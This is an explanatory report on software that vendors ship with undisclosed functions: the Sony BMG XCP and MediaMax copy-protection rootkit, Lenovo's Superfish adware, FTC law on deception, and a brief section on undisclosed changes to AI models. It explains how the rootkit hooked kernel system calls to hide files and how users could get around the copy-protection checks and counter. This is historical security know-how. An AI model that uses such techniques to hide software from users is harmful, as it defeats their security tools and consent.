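# Hidden functions in software from legitimate vendors: the Sony BMG rootkit, Lenovo's Superfish, and undisclosed changes to AI models

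## Software from the official source that hides what it does

In April 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, began selling music CDs that carried XCP, a copy-protection program by the British firm First 4 Internet. On Windows computers, XCP limited the buyer to three copies of the disc. It also hid itself with a rootkit, which is software that conceals files, processes or settings from the user and security tools. That October, Windows specialist Mark Russinovich ran a rootkit detector he had co-written and found hidden files on his own computer, which he traced to a Van Zant album he had bought. He published the finding on October 31. Two weeks later Sony BMG announced it was pulling the discs from stores. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, brought charges against the company. The FTC's *Complaint* (2007) put sales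 at about 3 million XCP discs. Sony BMG settled without admitting to breaking the law.

In August 2014, Lenovo, one of the largest makers of personal computers, began selling laptops with an advertising program called VisualDiscovery already installed. The program, written by a small California company called Superfish, showed advertisements for similar products when a shopper's cursor rested on a picture of a product. To do this on encrypted pages, it placed itself between the browser and every website. Nobody told buyers about this, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against Lenovo. A security researcher reported problems to Lenovo in September 2014. Others published the details on February 19, 2015, and Lenovo stopped shipping the program about a day later. By then, it was on several hundred thousand American laptops. Lenovo agreed to settle with the FTC and 32 state attorneys general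 in September 2017 (FTC, 2017).

Both products came from their official source, the company entitled to publish them, and no outsider had tampered with them. Russinovich had followed the usual advice. eWeek's *Sony DRM Uses Rootkit Techniques* quotes him as writing that he installed software only "from reputable sources". That habit protects users against impostors, but not against a rootkit supplied by the reputable source itself. In *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) said the only thing that made this rootkit legitimate was that a multinational corporation had installed it and not a criminal gang.

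A buyer who checks that a product is genuine learns only who made it, not what it does. In this report, "concealed functionality" means behavior that a vendor builds into a product, or ships with it, without adequately disclosing it to the user.

### What a digital signature proves

The standard check on software is a digital signature. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which computes a short number that changes if even one character of the file changes. The publisher then signs that number with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can hash the file again and compare the result with the signed number. If the two match, the file came from the holder of the key and nobody has altered it since, but it can still contain anything the publisher chose to put there.

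After the outcry over Sony BMG's copy protection, First 4 Internet and SunnComm, the maker of Sony BMG's second copy-protection system, MediaMax, each supplied a removal tool that worked through a browser component. Russinovich noted in a November 2005 blog post on the removal procedure that First 4 Internet had signed its component. SunnComm had also signed its own, according to the Princeton computer scientists J. Alex Halderman and Felten in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*. The signatures correctly identified each component's maker, but Halderman and Felten found that either component, once installed, would let a malicious website run any code on the user's machine.

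Comparing a tampered copy of a program with the original exposes the tampering, but this test can't detect a function that the vendor concealed in the original. An XCP disc would have exactly matched another pressing of the same album or Sony BMG's own master. The useful comparison is between the product's behavior and the vendor's account of it, which requires someone to run the product, observe what it does, and read the packaging and license.

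Checking what a program does takes much more work than checking that it is authentic. Comparing hashes can confirm authenticity in seconds, but a week of watching a program run cannot rule out a function that has not yet triggered. Few buyers could do this kind of testing at all. In a footnote to its policy on unfair practices, the FTC (1980) conceded that consumers could in theory avoid many injuries by hiring experts to test every product in advance, but that this may cost too much to be practical.

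### Where the two programs sat

The kernel is the core of an operating system such as Windows. It controls the hardware and memory, and ordinary programs depend on it for nearly everything, including listing the files in a folder. A driver is code that runs inside the kernel, usually to operate a device such as a CD drive. It has the kernel's powers, so it can change the results that every other program gets from the kernel. XCP's driver removed XCP's own files from those results, so an antivirus program that requested a list of files got one without them. A mistake in a driver is also more serious than one in an ordinary program, because it can crash the whole computer.

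Windows normally warned users before installing an unsigned driver, since Microsoft had not tested such drivers for reliability. XCP's drivers were unsigned, but Russinovich (2005) explains in *Inside Sony's Rootkit* that Windows checked for signatures only when drivers were installed through its Plug and Play system, which XCP's installer did not use. A signature would have shown that the drivers had gone through Microsoft's reliability tests, but those tests did not cover whether Sony BMG had told its customers about the drivers.

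VisualDiscovery worked on the connection between browser and website. When an address begins with "https", the two encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. To show that it is not an impostor, the website first presents a certificate, an electronic credential that ties its name to its key. An issuing authority signs the certificate, and the browser accepts it if the signature leads back to one of the root certificates stored on the computer. Otherwise, the browser warns the user. A root certificate makes the computer trust every website certificate signed with its key.

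VisualDiscovery installed its own root certificate and replaced each site's certificate with one signed by Superfish's key. This made it a man-in-the-middle, able to read or alter what the user and the site sent each other. The browser would show a secure connection to a bank, for example, when that connection actually ended at an advertising program on the same laptop. The FTC also alleged that VisualDiscovery did not properly check the certificates it replaced, so users got no warning when a site's certificate was invalid, as a fake site's might be.

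### Hidden, in the fine print, unwanted, or a mistake

Software vendors conventionally get a user's permission through an end user license agreement (EULA), which the user accepts or declines on screen before installation. Halderman and Felten write that, in theory, the EULA tells the user the general scope and purpose of the software, and a user who declines does not get the software. In practice, vendors are less strict, and complaints about them tend to conflate several kinds of behavior that should be distinguished.

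A function is hidden if someone who carefully read everything the vendor supplied would still not know about it. XCP's license mentioned an application for digital rights management (DRM), software that limits how a buyer can copy or use content. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sony aims at pirates* that the license did not mention a rootkit. The license also did not mention that the music player on the disc contacted Sony's servers, according to *More on Sony* (Russinovich, 2005).

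Concealing files does not by itself put a product in this class. Symantec's Norton Undelete cloaked the folders where it kept backup copies so that users would not delete them by accident. But users could see that they had the product, update it and uninstall it. Russinovich thought this very different from Sony BMG's case, though he still advised vendors against cloaking because malicious programs can use it to hide.

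Other functions are disclosed only in the fine print, and of the four classes this one leaves a vendor the most room to argue. Many of the copy-protected discs carried a statement about protection software, but Halderman and Felten found these statements generally confusing and tiny, with no explicit warning that software would install or run as soon as the disc was inserted. How much such a mention excuses is disputed. In *Premature Victory Declaration?*, Russinovich feared that if Sony BMG had put one sentence about hidden software deep in the license, its conduct would have been just as unethical but legal in most states. In a letter to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, the FTC (2007) declined to say that disclosure in a license alone is insufficient in every case. It said it would consider how much the information mattered to consumers and what overall impression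 they got.

Customers may dislike a function even when the vendor discloses it. A member of the public urged the FTC to ban DRM software as malware. The FTC (2007) replied that DRM had legitimate uses. It faulted Sony BMG for hiding vulnerable software and installing it without adequate notice or consent, not for the mere act of installing DRM. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) allowed the company to keep limiting copies if it disclosed the limit on the packaging and on the screen, and had the user click to agree before it installed anything.

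XCP's driver had an accidental flaw that let a program crash Windows by passing the driver an invalid file name. Cary Sherman, president of the Recording Industry Association of America, tried to present the whole affair as an accident of this kind, saying that the technology had "contained a security vulnerability of which they were unaware". Russinovich answered that the software also hid from customers, could not be uninstalled, and sent information to Sony without consent. It is hard to do any of that by accident. Halderman and Felten thought users who would have forgiven a few bugs were so angry because these were deliberate choices.

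Outsiders cannot always tell what a vendor intended. In some circumstances, MediaMax became permanently active on the computers of people who had declined its license. Halderman and Felten suggested that SunnComm had either never tested for those circumstances or had known about the problem and gone ahead, but they could not tell which. Not knowing about a problem is also not a complete defense for a vendor. In 2007 the FTC said it was not charging Sony BMG with failing to test its software, but in 2017 it charged Lenovo with failing to take reasonable steps to assess the security risks of the programs it preinstalled.

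### Deceptive and unfair practices

The FTC brought both cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests.

The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a letter to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. It also does not hold a seller responsible for every foolish interpretation, and gives the example of a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency presumes that information about a product's safety, purpose or cost is material. Fine print, or accurate information given after the sale has begun, may not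 be enough to correct a misleading impression.

It is difficult to decide when an omission is deceptive. According to the same letter, an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information. It must leave a claim or a reasonable expectation misleading. Selling a product can itself create expectations, because it implies that the product is fit for its purpose. The FTC used this kind of reasoning against Sony BMG. It argued that by selling CDs, the company had implied that people could play, copy and transfer the music on a computer in the usual ways, and that it had not adequately disclosed the limits.

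A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claim, express or implied. The FTC's policy, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994 as 15 U.S.C. 45(n), requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional distress ordinarily does not count. Leaving out technical detail is not automatically unfair, since the omission may lower the price.

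Concealment bears most directly on whether consumers could have avoided the injury. The FTC reasoned in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) that buyers could not have protected themselves from software they did not know existed. That reasoning was never tested at trial. Both FTC cases ended in consent orders, which are binding settlements usually made without an admission of wrongdoing, so no judge ruled on the charges.

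### The terms for AI models

An AI language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that adjusts them for purposes such as teaching the model a skill or making it refuse certain requests. A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's messages. It changes how the model responds without changing the weights, and users often cannot see it. The developer of a downloadable model publishes the weights, and people run them on their own machines. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users send it text and get replies. An undisclosed modification is a change to a released model, or to the software around it, that alters the model's behavior and is not adequately disclosed to users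 by the developer.

The owner of a downloaded model can hash the file to confirm that it is the one the developer published, and the file will be the same next year. The owner learns even less from a match about what the software does than with XCP, because Russinovich could disassemble a driver and follow its instructions one by one, and nobody can yet read billions of weights that way. The user of a hosted model has no file to hash. The website's certificate shows that the connection leads to the developer's server, where the developer can replace the weights or rewrite the system prompt between messages.

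## 2003 to 2005: how Sony BMG's copy protection installed and hid itself

Sony BMG licensed two copy protection programs, XCP from First 4 Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm, a small American company. Halderman and Felten argue that much of what went wrong happened because a record label and a small vendor wanted different things from such software.

Copy protection on a CD can't keep music off file-sharing networks, because if one buyer makes an unprotected copy and shares it, everyone can download it. Halderman and Felten believed that decision makers in the industry knew this, whatever the industry said in public. A more realistic aim was to limit copying at home, since someone who couldn't get a copy from a friend might buy the disc. A label that could stop customers from moving songs to an iPod could also charge them for doing it, although the disc would then be worth less to them.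 Sony BMG had an extra reason to make iPods inconvenient, because Sony sold music players that competed with Apple's.

Sony BMG paid for the technology, so the vendors, First 4 Internet and SunnComm, mainly had to please the label. But they were start-ups with few assets and little reputation to lose, so they could find a security risk acceptable that would have alarmed Sony BMG, which had a famous brand and a lot of capital at stake. Each installation also gave the vendors a benefit that the label did not share. Once a vendor's software was on a computer, it could control discs from any label that used the same protection, so a vendor with more installations had more to offer its next customer.

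If Sony BMG had known exactly what it was licensing, it could have insisted on safer software, and none of this would have mattered. Halderman and Felten thought it probably didn't know. They inferred this from the companies' business positions, not from evidence of what anyone at the label had read or approved, and the inference doesn't clear the label of blame. Mulligan and Perzanowski (2007), in *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, a law review article on the case, conclude that even the most charitable interpretation of Sony BMG's planning shows that it undervalued security and privacy.

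In *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, Felten and Halderman also gave a technical reason for the vendors' behavior. An audio CD has to play in ordinary CD players, so a label cannot encrypt the music. Earlier protection schemes had arranged the data on the disc in ways meant to confuse computers, but computers kept getting better at reading such discs. The remaining option was to put software on the buyer's computer that interfered with copying. This software did nothing for buyers, so its designers had to get it installed, and then keep it installed, against the buyers' wishes. Spyware designers face the same two problems, and Felten and Halderman thought it no coincidence that two rival firms had ended up using spyware's methods.

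This argument does not fully explain the concealment. By their own count, only two of the three major CD protection technologies had proved to have serious side effects by early 2006, and SunnComm's worked without a rootkit. The incentives made concealment attractive but did not force vendors to use it.

### From the disc to the hard drive

A predecessor of Sony BMG began selling discs with MediaMax version 3 in 2003, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment*. Sony BMG added version 5 in January 2005 and XCP in April. (First 4 Internet told eWeek that XCP had started in March.)

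Both products relied on autorun, a Windows feature that was on by default. When someone inserted a disc, Windows looked for a file called autorun.inf and carried out the commands in it. Software publishers commonly used autorun to open a menu or offer an installation, but it would run any program the disc specified. Users could easily prevent this by holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc, or by covering its outer edge with tape or felt-tip ink, because the music was near the center and the software near the edge. Mac and Linux computers had no autorun. MediaMax discs included a Mac version, but it installed only if the owner found the installer and double-clicked it.

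Buyers got little warning from the packaging. Mulligan and Perzanowski describe a "Content Protected" logo on the spine and a small grid on the back with general information and system requirements. Russinovich had bought his Van Zant album from Amazon and noticed only later that the album's page mentioned the copy protection.

The first time a user inserted an XCP disc, autorun started an installer that displayed the license. XCP's drivers were not yet in place while the license was on the screen, so the user could ignore it and switch to a copying program. To prevent this, First 4 Internet had the installer repeatedly compare the names of all running programs with a built-in list of nearly 200 copying programs. If it found a match, it replaced the license with a warning and a 30-second countdown. If the program was still running when the countdown ended, the installer ejected the disc and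 quit.

Halderman and Felten listed several ways around this check. A user could rename the copying program, shut down the installer with the Windows Task Manager, or use a copying program that was not on the list. First 4 Internet had no way to update the list on discs it had already shipped, so the check would get weaker every year.

XCP also had a cruder defense, an extra data track that made Windows treat the disc as a data CD and hid the songs from iTunes and Windows Media Player. More advanced copying programs, which sent commands directly to the drive, could still read the songs.

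If the user declined the license, the installer ejected the disc and stopped. If the user accepted, it installed everything, including the rootkit. The license described only "a small proprietary software program" that would protect the audio files on that CD. Felten and Halderman point out that this hardly covers a rootkit. The software also restricted every XCP disc the user inserted from then on, not just that CD. Mulligan and Perzanowski report that the license also barred customers from using the CD on an office computer, limited Sony BMG's liability to $5, and let the company use backdoors in the software to enforce its rights without notice.

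### MediaMax after a refusal

SunnComm closed the same gap by installing and starting a driver before showing the license. When a user inserted a MediaMax disc, the installer copied the driver, sbcphid.sys, into the Windows drivers folder, registered it with Windows, and started it. The installer set the driver's startup type to "Manual", so Windows would not start it again after the next shutdown. Declining the license ejected the disc, but the driver kept running until the user turned off the computer, and its file stayed on the hard drive permanently. MediaMax version 5 also copied about 12 megabytes of player files before showing the license and left those behind as well.

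The FTC alleged that files remained after a refusal only with version 5. Halderman and Felten, who tested three albums with each version, say both versions left the driver behind.

Halderman at first believed that the driver could become permanently active only if the user accepted the license. He had started each of his tests from a fresh copy of Windows and followed a fixed script. Then a reader of his blog, who called himself free980211, reported that the driver sometimes became permanent when he used the same disc more than once. Halderman tested again and confirmed it in Princeton CITP's *MediaMax Permanently Installs and Runs Unwanted Software, Even If User Declines EULA* (2005), a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He found three sequences that could do this to someone who declined every time:

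- a version 3 disc, then a version 5 disc
- a version 5 disc, then a version 3 disc
- a version 5 disc, a restart, then the same disc or another version 5 disc

Suppose someone inserts a version 5 album on Monday, declines, and shuts down the computer. If they try the album again on Tuesday and decline again, the installer may change the driver's startup type from "Manual" to "Auto", which makes Windows load the driver every time it starts. The same can happen if the two attempts are weeks or months apart.

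Halderman and Felten linked this to a part of the installer that was apparently meant to upgrade older copies of the driver. If so, the installer failed to distinguish customers who had accepted an earlier version from those who had refused it. That could have been an oversight. But SunnComm had to design the installer to copy the driver to the disk before asking, and Halderman and Felten had no doubt that this was deliberate. They found it hard to reconcile with the law or with ethics, but consistent with the vendor's interest in getting its software onto as many computers as possible.

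The leftover files were dangerous too. Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos of iSEC Partners, a security firm, found that MediaMax set the permissions on its folder so that any user of the computer could replace the programs inside it. The next person to play a MediaMax disc would then run the replacement, probably with an administrator's powers, since the MediaMax player needed them. Halderman and Felten found a variant of this attack that worked even if nobody had accepted the license. As soon as someone inserted a disc, the installer checked the version of one of the leftover files in a way that ran any code an attacker had put there. People who had declined the license had no reason to think they needed a fix.

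### How the rootkit worked

When an ordinary Windows program needs a list of files, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. Each kind of system call has a number, and the kernel keeps a table that matches each number to the memory address of the function that handles that call. When a program makes a call, the kernel looks up the number, runs the function at that address, and returns the result.

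The XCP rootkit was a driver called aries.sys, which Windows loaded early each time it started. The driver replaced the addresses of five Windows functions in the table with the addresses of its own functions, so any program that called one of those five reached XCP's code first. XCP's code could then run the original Windows function and edit the result before returning it, and the program would not detect the change.

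Russinovich knew this technique well because he and his colleague Bryce Cogswell had pioneered it on Windows in 1996. They used it in Regmon, a tool for watching how programs use the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. He thought First 4 Internet's programmer had probably worked from a published sample rootkit that reused code from Regmon.

Aries looked for one thing, a name beginning with the characters $sys$. It changed the results of four calls and left the fifth alone.

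| System call | What it normally does | What Aries changed |
|---|---|---|
| NtQueryDirectoryFile | Lists what is in a folder | Removed $sys$ names from the list |
| NtCreateFile | Opens a file or folder | Reported $sys$ items as not found |
| NtEnumerateKey | Lists entries in the registry | Removed $sys$ names from the list |
| NtQuerySystemInformation | Reports on the system, including which processes are running | Removed $sys$ processes from that list |
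| NtOpenKey | Opens a registry entry | Nothing |

Russinovich reasoned that if Aries had blocked the fifth function, NtOpenKey, in the same way as NtCreateFile, Windows could not have opened the registry entries for XCP's own components, and they would not have started. He suspected that the developer had noticed this, removed the filter, and forgotten to remove the interception.

XCP's own software needed to find its files, so Aries checked the name of the process making the call before filtering anything. If that name also began with $sys$, Aries returned the real result.

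XCP kept its files in $sys$filesystem, a subfolder of the Windows folder System32. In a simplified example, System32 contains only three items: calc.exe, notepad.exe and $sys$filesystem. An antivirus program, scanner.exe, requests a list of the folder's contents.

1. The request becomes a call to NtQueryDirectoryFile. The kernel looks up the address in its table and goes to Aries.
2. Aries checks who is asking. The name "scanner.exe" does not begin with $sys$, so the filter applies.
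3. Aries runs the original Windows function and gets all three names.
4. It deletes $sys$filesystem and returns the other two. The antivirus program scans calc.exe and notepad.exe and reports that it has checked the whole folder.

When XCP's background program, $sys$DRMServer.exe, requests the same list, the call also reaches Aries. Because this caller's name begins with $sys$, Aries runs the original function and returns all three names.

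Hettinga (2005), in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*, forwarded Russinovich's original blog post to a cryptography mailing list. In the post, Russinovich describes how a copy of Notepad disappeared from view when he named it $sys$notepad.exe. Aries hid anything whose name began with $sys$, not just XCP's own files, and malware authors soon took advantage of this.

The hiding was also incomplete. Russinovich found that he could still enter the hidden folder by typing its name, $sys$filesystem, at a command prompt, and that he could access most of the files in it. This required already knowing the folder's name.

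First 4 Internet denied that this was a rootkit. It told eWeek that the technology was part of a CD copy-protection system meant to be both secure and easy for buyers to use. The technology's role in copy protection doesn't answer the objection. Felten and Halderman thought its apparent purpose was to make XCP harder for users to find and remove, and it is hard to see how hiding files from a computer's owner makes a CD easier to use.

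### How little the hiding protected

Aries also hid the record of how many copies of an album the user could still make. XCP allowed three copies per album and kept the count in a file called $sys$parking. It scrambled the file with a random number, called a pad, and stored the pad in a hidden part of the registry.

The scrambling used XOR, written ⊕, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If x is the number of copies left and p is the pad, the file contains x ⊕ p. Applying XOR with p again restores x.

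Halderman and Felten showed that a user who wanted to change the count to some other number y did not need the pad at all. The user only had to combine the scrambled value with x ⊕ y:

(x ⊕ p) ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y ⊕ p

The two x's cancel out, leaving the new number correctly scrambled. For example, suppose the count is 3 (011 in binary) and the pad is 101, so the file contains 011 ⊕ 101 = 110. To get 7 copies (111), the user computes 011 ⊕ 111 = 100 and XORs it with the file's contents, which changes them to 010. XCP unscrambles this with the pad and gets 111, or 7 copies.

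Using a rootkit to hide the file that held the copy counter exposed customers to the rootkit's risks. The hiding did add an obstacle, since a user would have to disable the rootkit to reach the file. But a determined user could reset the counter at will with an even simpler attack, by backing up the file, making three copies and then restoring it.

### False names

Aries hid files, registry entries and processes, but users could still find XCP's background program in the list of Windows services, which are programs that run without a window. It appeared there as "Plug and Play Device Manager". Plug and Play is the real Windows system for recognizing new hardware, and Russinovich thought the label was an obvious attempt to make people believe the program was a core part of Windows. He noted in his next post that the rootkit driver had a similar label, "Network Control Manager". Many of the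 hidden files were labeled as part of a product called "Essential System Tools". XCP stored its pad under the name "ClassID", a standard Windows term for something else.

These names are better evidence of intent than the rootkit itself, because it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for labeling copy protection as a hardware manager than for hiding files. Symantec, for example, hid backup folders to protect them from accidental deletion.

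SunnComm similarly hid its driver, on a smaller scale, by keeping it out of the normal Windows screen for managing drivers. Neither product appeared in "Add or Remove Programs", where users would look first, or came with an uninstaller.

XCP kept using processor time even if the user never played the CD again. Russinovich found that every two seconds its background program examined the files of all the programs running on the computer, querying each one eight times. This used one to two percent of the processor's time, even after he had closed the music player.

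### Spoiling the music

Windows allows a filter driver to sit above or below another driver and change what passes between that driver and the rest of the system. XCP placed one filter on the CD drive and another on the channel that connected the drive to the computer. MediaMax used the sbcphid.sys driver for the same purpose. Both programs checked each inserted disc for their own protection. If they found it, they corrupted the music sent to any program that tried to read it. XCP replaced the music with random noise. MediaMax shifted the sound about at random, so that the disc seemed to be badly scratched. The drivers exempted the player that came on the disc by giving it a private way to read the music.

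This design made XCP risky to remove by hand. When Russinovich deleted its drivers, his CD drive disappeared from Windows, because Windows does not start a device if one of its registered filters is missing. He had to find and delete the filters' registry entries, which Windows had locked even against administrators, and few people could have done that. XCP's drivers also loaded in Safe Mode, the reduced version of Windows used for repairs, so a serious fault in one of them could have made recovery very difficult.

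MediaMax recognized its own discs by a watermark, a pattern of tiny inaudible changes to the sound. Halderman and Felten logged every command sent to the CD drive and found that the driver read a very short piece of audio nearly five seconds into each track. They then compared three releases of Velvet Revolver's *Contraband*. The Japanese release had no protection, the European one had a different kind, and the American one had MediaMax. The audio on the Japanese and European discs was identical, but the American disc differed slightly in certain places, and these differences were the watermark. It was fragile, and a user could remove it by converting the songs to MP3 and burning them to a new CD.

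Buyers who used the official player could listen to the album, burn up to three copies (with XCP or MediaMax version 5) and save the songs in a restricted Microsoft format. They could not move the songs directly to an iPod, by far the most popular portable player. Sony BMG blamed Apple for this, but it also sent instructions for a workaround to any customer who filled out a form on its website. Customers had to save the songs in the Microsoft format, burn them to a blank CD, and copy that CD into iTunes. The resulting files had no copy protection, so Sony BMG was telling customers how to get around the limits that its drivers were installed to enforce.

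### What the players sent

The players also contacted servers over the internet. Russinovich recorded his computer's network traffic while the XCP player started, and saw it send the number 668, presumably the code for his album, to an address registered to Sony. The server replied with the date a certain file had last changed. He concluded that the player was checking for new artwork and lyrics. Princeton CITP's *Sony Shipping Spyware from SunnComm, Too* (2005) describes similar behavior in MediaMax, which sent a 32-character code to a SunnComm server every time the user played a protected disc.

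First 4 Internet replied that the player only fetched banners, that communication was "one-way", and that nobody collected any information about the customer. Russinovich answered (blog archive, Microsoft 2005) that the player had to send the album's code to request a banner, and that any internet request also reveals the computer's IP address, the number that identifies its connection. With ordinary logging, the server would record which album someone had played, when, and from what address. He added that First 4 Internet was in no position to say what Sony did with its own servers.

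Russinovich doubted Sony was using this information to track people, and he thought most users would have welcomed the updates if the company had told them. The FTC later alleged that the servers recorded the date and time of each contact, and that the company used the information to choose images and promotional messages. The FTC also found the same behavior on some discs without copy protection, so limiting copies did not fully explain it.

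The vendors denied this, which was worse than leaving it out. Mulligan and Perzanowski note that the license expressly stated that the software would collect no information about the user or the computer, and that SunnComm and Sony BMG gave similar assurances on their websites. The industry had reason to know that people cared about this kind of tracking. Some years earlier, a security consultant discovered that the RealJukebox music player was reporting which CDs each customer listened to, and its maker, RealNetworks, quickly issued a patch to stop it.

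### How many discs

Published counts of the discs vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | XCP | MediaMax | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halderman and Felten, from a 2005 class action complaint | More than 4.7 million | More than 20 million | Sony BMG discs that carried the software |
| Mulligan and Perzanowski, largely from press reports | 4.7 million, of which about 2.6 million unsold | 20 million | XCP discs recalled; MediaMax discs distributed |
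| FTC, 2007 | About 3 million | 8.4 million (version 3) and 5.7 million (version 5) | Discs sold |

The 4.7 million figure therefore includes discs still in warehouses and stores. Without those, customers had about 2.1 million XCP discs at the time of the recall, well below the FTC's 3 million. Mulligan and Perzanowski mention that stores in many states still had copy-protected discs on sale after the recall, which may explain some of the difference, but nobody has published a full reconciliation. For MediaMax, the FTC's two figures add up to 14.1 million. The remaining 6 million or so had probably been shipped but not sold.

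The FTC's sales figures are the best of these for measuring harm to customers, since unsold discs didn't install anything, but they don't show how many computers were affected. Many buyers played their CDs only on a stereo, and some had a Mac or had turned off autorun. One disc could also install its software on several computers.

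## October 2005 to early 2006: discovery, recall and faulty removal tools

In the summer of 2005, John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer repair business in Manhattan, kept finding the same strangely named files on his customers' machines. His antivirus software did not flag them. When he deleted them, the CD drive stopped working, and he usually had to reinstall Windows to fix it. This had happened six or seven times by September 30, when he found the files on his own computer. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal*, he remembered that he had just bought and played Amerie's CD *Touch*, and then saw the words "Content Enhanced and Protected" on its case.

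Guarino emailed his logs to F-Secure, a Finnish security company whose software he had used to detect the files. F-Secure bought two CDs from Amazon on October 3 to investigate, according to its blog, *News from the Lab* (2005). Its researchers were at first reluctant to call the software a threat because it was obviously meant to protect music. They changed their minds once they saw that it would also hide a virus.

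Accounts differ on when Sony BMG learned of the problem. Freedom to Tinker (2005), the blog where Felten and Halderman published their findings, cites a BusinessWeek story that dates F-Secure's first contact to October 4. Pollstar reports that F-Secure emailed the disc manufacturer, Sony DADC, which forwarded the message to Sony BMG on October 7. In IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*, F-Secure's Mikko Hyppönen says the company warned Sony BMG about hidden malware on October 7, while an unnamed Sony BMG insider says the security issues came up only in mid-October. F-Secure and Sony BMG agreed that F-Secure spelled out the full problem on October 17, in a written report that called XCP a "major security risk". The public learned of the problem two weeks later.

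F-Secure and First 4 Internet held a conference call on October 20. According to F-Secure, First 4 Internet argued that there was no real problem because few people knew about the vulnerability, and that a new version due early in 2006 would fix it on future discs. F-Secure thought the only solution was to stop distributing the existing version. It kept quiet, partly to avoid tipping off virus writers and partly because security companies customarily give a vendor time to prepare a fix. Nick FitzGerald (2005) wrote on a security mailing list that some other antivirus specialists had known for about a week and had also promised silence.

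Felten thought it was a mistake to see this as an ordinary vulnerability report, because First 4 Internet had designed the cloaking itself. Vendors usually don't know about a flaw until a researcher points it out. As far as he could see, F-Secure could have told the companies only one thing they didn't already know, which was that it planned to treat their program as malware. F-Secure's fear of virus writers proved justified when the first malware to use the cloak appeared within two weeks of publication. But two weeks of publicity also led to a recall, after almost four weeks of private contact had produced only a plan for future discs.

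### Comparing two views of the same computer

Russinovich found the copy protection by chance while testing a new version of RootkitRevealer, his and Cogswell's detector, for false alarms on his own computer. He published his findings on October 31 without first contacting Sony BMG.

RootkitRevealer lists a computer's files and registry entries twice, first through the normal Windows system calls that any program would use, and then by reading and interpreting the raw data on the disk. It reports any differences between the two lists (Russinovich, 2006, *RootkitRevealer v1.71*).

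XCP's rootkit driver, Aries, could alter only the first list, because it did not change the data on the disk. Suppose again that a folder contains calc.exe, notepad.exe and $sys$filesystem. The normal request returns the first two names and the raw reading returns all three, so RootkitRevealer reports $sys$filesystem as hidden.

An antivirus program that looks for known malicious files can't recognize a new one until someone has analyzed it. Guarino's up-to-date antivirus software and three or four antispyware programs had not warned him. Comparing two views of a system requires no prior knowledge of the product, because hiding something makes the views differ. F-Secure's detector, BlackLight, exposed XCP similarly, by finding more files than Windows Explorer displayed.

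A difference between the lists does not prove that there is a rootkit. Windows hides some of its own disk records, and files created or deleted during the scan also show up, so someone has to examine the results. The method also can't detect a rootkit that leaves files and registry entries visible, and according to Microsoft's *Updated RootkitRevealer*, it works only while the cloaking is active. In theory, a rootkit could falsify the raw readings too, although Russinovich had not seen one sophisticated enough to do it. Scanning the disk after starting the computer from a clean CD is more reliable, because the installed copy of Windows and any rootkit inside it are not running.

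RootkitRevealer also could not identify who had hidden the files. Their names were so suspicious that Russinovich ruled out a bug in his detector. With a debugger, he printed the kernel's table of system calls, saw that several addresses pointed outside the kernel, and traced one of them to Aries. After he disabled Aries and restarted, the hidden files became visible, and most of them contained First 4 Internet's name. A web search showed that the company sold copy protection to record labels, which reminded him of the Van Zant CD. When he played the disc, one of the previously hidden programs used more processor time. He then confirmed that this program was communicating with the music player.

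The post, which Hettinga forwarded that day, describes these steps and names the tools, so other specialists could check the steps. But eWeek reported that Russinovich was reluctant to discuss how the copy protection worked because he feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing such protection.

### "Not a rootkit"

First 4 Internet's chief executive, Mathew Gilliat-Smith, denied that XCP was a rootkit. He also told eWeek that rootkit technology was not malicious in itself and that antivirus companies used it widely, which was an awkward defense to offer alongside the denial.

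Whether XCP was a rootkit depends partly on the definition. In his post, Russinovich defined rootkits by what they hide from diagnostic and security software, and XCP clearly met that definition. Felten and Halderman gave a narrower one, "malicious software designed to hide evidence of a system intrusion". Under that definition, First 4 Internet could argue that copy protection is not malicious and that a user who clicks "accept" has not suffered an intrusion. But the license did not mention the hidden driver, so it is hard to see how the user had agreed to it. The danger was the same under either definition, since Aries would hide a virus whatever First 4 Internet's motives were. F-Secure accepted that DRM software was not malicious but still called XCP a rootkit.

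Gilliat-Smith was right that some security products used cloaking. Symantec's Norton Undelete did, and so did Kaspersky's antivirus program, which hid the scanning records it attached to files so that they would not confuse other software. Russinovich thought both companies meant the cloaking to benefit customers, not themselves.

Sony BMG's website said that the software prevented unlimited copying and was "otherwise inactive", according to *Security firms react to rootkit* (2005), a news report. Russinovich had already found that it stayed active when the music player was closed. Sony BMG also denied that the cloaking created any "potential security vulnerabilities", although F-Secure had warned the company of one in October.

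On November 4, Thomas Hesse, the president of Sony BMG's global digital business, told National Public Radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is" and asked why they should care about it. Most people probably didn't know the term, but many customers objected once they learned that software was hiding on their computers. At a conference on piracy the following week, Stewart Baker of the US Department of Homeland Security reminded the entertainment industry that "it's your intellectual property" but "it's not your computer".

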